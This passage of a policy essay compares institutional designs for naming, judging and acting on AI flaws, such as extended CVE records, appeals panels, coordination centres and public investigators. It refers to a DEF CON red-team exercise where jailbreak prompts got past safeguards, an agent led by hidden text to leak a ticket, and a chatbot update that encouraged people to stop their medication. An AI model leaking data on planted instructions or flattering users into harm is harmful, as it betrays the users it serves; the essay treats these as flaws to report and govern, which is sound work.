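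Vendors could exploit this by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, users can report flaws in that use even if the card never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend public disclosure of a harmful behaviour that falls outside the card. The proposal sets no deadlines for the panel and describes no way to appeal its decisions.

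Cattell and colleagues planned to test independent adjudication at the 2024 DEF CON exercise, but OLMo's own safety staff judged the reports, so the exercise is better evidence about workload than about independence. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, write that the panel received 200 reports in two days and sent most back at the first stage of review. Many showed only that a single prompt had got past the safeguards once.

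The panel changed its standards as it went. It introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the end of the first day, it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer found this frustrating but learned to demonstrate general failures and eventually earned $2,350. A permanent panel would need more stable rules, or it could give two companies different verdicts on the same behaviour a day apart.

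The panel also found that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more loosely than expected, so that when it detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer. To judge the jailbreak fairly, a panel would have to check how each of the five companies had connected its filters, since the model might not be the main problem.

### Passing reports on and adding them up

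A disclosure coordination centre would send each report to the right people without ruling on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends such centres, drawing on earlier work on flaw reporting. Recipients would subscribe to tags, so Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might receive every report about cybersecurity. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool, already offers a similar service, but the person reporting chooses the recipients.

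A centre would help most with the jailbreak, because all five companies could hear about it within minutes. But each company would still make its own judgment, with no common ruling to appeal. In the leak case, the centre could alert the vendor, its model supplier and a security agency, but the vendor could reply that nothing was wrong. A rejected loan applicant's report would be hard for any recipient to assess on its own.

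In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose looking for patterns across many such reports. Investigators already do this with VAERS, the US vaccine safety system, which collects reports of illness after vaccination. They look for vaccines with more reports of a condition than expected. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

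By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by patterns in its database, although academics have found worrying trends there. A coordination centre that only forwarded reports could have the same weakness.

Suppose a non-profit collects complaints about the biased lender. The affected group makes up 20% of applicants but 50% of complainants, so its members are four times as likely to complain as other applicants. They may suffer more harm, or they may just be more willing to complain. If good evidence shows that they are at most twice as willing, at least a twofold difference remains unexplained. That would justify an investigation, but it would not prove discrimination, since the groups might also differ in income or debt.

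Who runs the system affects what happens next. A bank that collected its own complaints could check its records and change the model quickly, but it could also ignore the pattern. A non-profit could go to the press or a court, but it would have little data beyond the complaints. Developers can act fast when users complain. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began to complain that the chatbot had, among other things, encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues suspect that widespread attention on social media helped, and a problem affecting a few loan applicants might never get that attention.

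### Investigators with legal powers

Some proposals would give a public body the job of investigating AI incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a similar framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, designed for Utah.

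Aviation keeps airlines, their regulators and crash investigators separate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. The EU's AI Act does less to separate these roles. It requires providers to investigate their own incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the results.

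An investigator would be most useful if it could demand evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools. In the leak case, these could show which agent read the hidden text, whose privileges it had and how it copied the ticket. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a 2026 US bill would require companies to preserve such records, including model weights, for certain incidents.

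Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. These deadlines apply to notification, and deciding whether a flaw is real could take months.

An investigator of major incidents would probably not take up the leak if only a researcher had tested it, but might take up a jailbreak that helped with weapons instead of an ordinary poison. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let a government agency investigate threats to national security and order all relevant AI providers to improve their procedures. No other design here could compel all five companies to act. In the biased lender case, an existing financial or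 equality regulator would know the law and could demand the bank's records. A company could normally challenge an order in court, but a researcher whose report an agency ignored might have no way to appeal.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Exposure to forum shopping | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended CVE | Strong on software, weak on bias | Low at first, since vendors often judge themselves | Many CNAs, but slow disputes | Moderate; vendors can also relabel flaws | Disputed tag, but only if a record exists |
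| Separate AI list | Varies by authority | Potentially high | Low so far | High if any authority can number any flaw | Rival entries that somebody has to link |
| Appeals panel | Can recruit specialists | High if vendors don't control its funding | Low | Low with one panel, though vendors can write narrow cards | One ruling |
| Coordination centre | Needs little, because it does not judge | High if its routing is neutral | High | Low at the centre, unchanged among recipients | Each recipient decides |
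| Combined individual reports | Strong on patterns, weak on causes | Depends on who runs the system | High, but patterns take time to appear | Low, though organised campaigns could distort the data | Measures how widespread a complaint is |
| Public investigator | High if it can hire specialists | High if separate from the regulator | A few large cases | Low in one country, higher across borders | Findings with reasons, then possibly a court |

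None of these designs does well on all five measures, but several would work together. A coordination centre could pass reports to the body that issues names, and that body could refer disputes to a panel. An investigator could then take the few cases that need compelled evidence.

### Splitting the four decisions

Different bodies can make the four decisions about a flaw. One option is to give out names freely and early, have somebody other than the vendor judge severity, and set out in law who must act. Leiserson and Lord's plan for a global catalogue already leaves duties to national programmes, partly because governments may reject a catalogue that takes over their regulatory powers.

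| Case | Name | Severity | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | One ID once somebody reproduces it, with the vendor's objection in the record | An independent scorer with access to the logs | Security law, with a short deadline if attackers are using the flaw |
| Jailbreak | One ID for the technique, with dated test results for all five models | Specialists who can tell whether the answers would help a poisoner | Each developer's policy, unless a law covers the danger |
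| Biased lender | One ID for the pattern once reports pass a set threshold | Statisticians with access to lending records | Discrimination law |

Naming a flaw would not settle whether it exists. The record could show whether someone had only reported the flaw, had reproduced it, or had persuaded the vendor to accept it, and a panel could decide contested cases. Different bodies could also classify the same flaw differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that several classification schemes can usefully coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine what companies must do.

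Leiserson and Lord would still let vendors supply severity scores, arguing that customers would punish a company caught repeatedly understating its flaws. Without routine scores from the NVD, somebody else would have to detect the understatement, perhaps by rescoring a random sample of flaws. Suppose the vendor and an independent scorer disagree on 100 flaws in the sample. If the disagreements were random, the chance that the vendor gave the lower score 65 or more times would be only about 0.2%. That result would be good evidence of bias, unless the independent scorer tended to score high.

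Vendors' duties should depend on evidence that attackers are using a flaw or that it has harmed many people, not just on its score. Leiserson and Lord note that placing extra burdens on vendors for "higher risk" flaws can encourage them to provide less information. Vendors have less control over evidence of attacks or widespread harm.

The split could fail if people treated a flaw's number as proof that the flaw is real. A customer might, for example, refuse to buy any product with an entry. To avoid this, scanners and contracts would have to use the status in the record as well as the number.

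### Noise, cost, accusations and liability

Free names could add to the AI-written reports that maintainers already struggle to check. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) proposes that an organisation release a finding only when the evidence, the independent checks and a person's approval all refer to the same version. This would prevent an AI from revising a report after somebody had approved it. A naming body could likewise require a test that others can repeat.

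McGregor and colleagues recommend filtering reporters by their track record. That would help with professional bug hunters, but it would be a mistake in the biased lender case, where most people would complain only once.

Reviewing reports also costs money. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and fields such as law or medicine need their own experts. They advise companies that cannot judge reports in a field to forbid that use and have the model refuse it. This would save work but could deprive people of a useful service. An appeals panel would be cheaper than reviewing everything, and Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and reporters to settle the vast majority of cases themselves. That seems optimistic for jailbreaks, because so many people can produce them. Leiserson and Lord's plan for funding the vulnerability catalogue relies mainly on governments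 and philanthropy. It allows company money if no small group of companies dominates and the payments do not affect results. The same conditions would make sense for an appeals panel.

A false report can harm a company, particularly if it alleges discrimination. Somebody could test a fair model hundreds of times and publish only the bad answers. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not hide the tests that the model had passed. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Public entries about a model's behaviour could reasonably require similar logs, but loan applicants cannot run such tests. Their complaints could stay confidential until somebody has checked the bank's records.

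Companies may also report less if their reports become evidence in court. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that the EU should follow aviation by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators. A law could stop claimants from using the report as evidence while letting them prove the harm in other ways. If they could not use other evidence, a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by reporting first. Researchers face legal risks too, and McGregor and colleagues call for protecting independent testing even where a company has no reporting programme.

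### What if the judges disagree?

The CVE rules lean towards assigning an identifier when a CNA is unsure. Whether that is sensible for AI depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a report describes a real flaw, M the cost of missing a real flaw, and F the cost of a false entry. On average, listing the report does less harm than leaving it out if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

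If missing a real flaw does nine times as much harm as listing a false one, it makes sense to list anything with more than a 10% chance of being real.

Suppose 20% of the reports that reach a three-person panel describe real flaws. Each judge decides independently, accepting 80% of real flaws and 10% of non-flaws. If two judges accept a report and one rejects it, there is a 78% chance that the flaw is real. If only one accepts it, the chance is 9%. The panel should list a report with a single vote only if missing a real flaw would do more than about ten times as much harm as listing a false one.

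A low bar could well be enough for a name that triggers nothing else, because a mistaken entry wastes some reading time and somebody can withdraw it. A missed flaw is harder to correct, since there may be no record to remind anyone to look again. If an entry forces thousands of companies to update their software, a false one is much more expensive, so at least a majority should agree to it. A single default for names and duties would therefore be too strict for names or too loose for duties.

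A generous default would fill the list with errors if most reports were wrong. If only 2% of reports describe real flaws, a report with one vote out of three has less than a 1% chance of describing a real flaw, and one with two votes has only about a 22% chance. Requiring reproducible evidence before a report reaches the panel would be better than demanding unanimous votes, which would also exclude many real flaws.

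The possible harms also differ among the three cases. If the five companies already know about the jailbreak, leaving it off a public list may do little harm. A missed pattern of bias could continue for years, but a false public accusation could also do serious damage. An early identifier could therefore be kept confidential. The CVE Program already reserves identifiers for unannounced flaws, and a body that handled bias could give the bank and its regulator a confidential reference number while it checked the data. If nobody confirmed the pattern by a fixed date, the number could lapse.

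More evidence will not settle every disagreement. In the leak case, as with Ray, the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about who should prevent the harm, so the calculation above does not apply. Listing the behaviour with both positions seems the better default here, since customers may need to restrict their agents whichever side is right.
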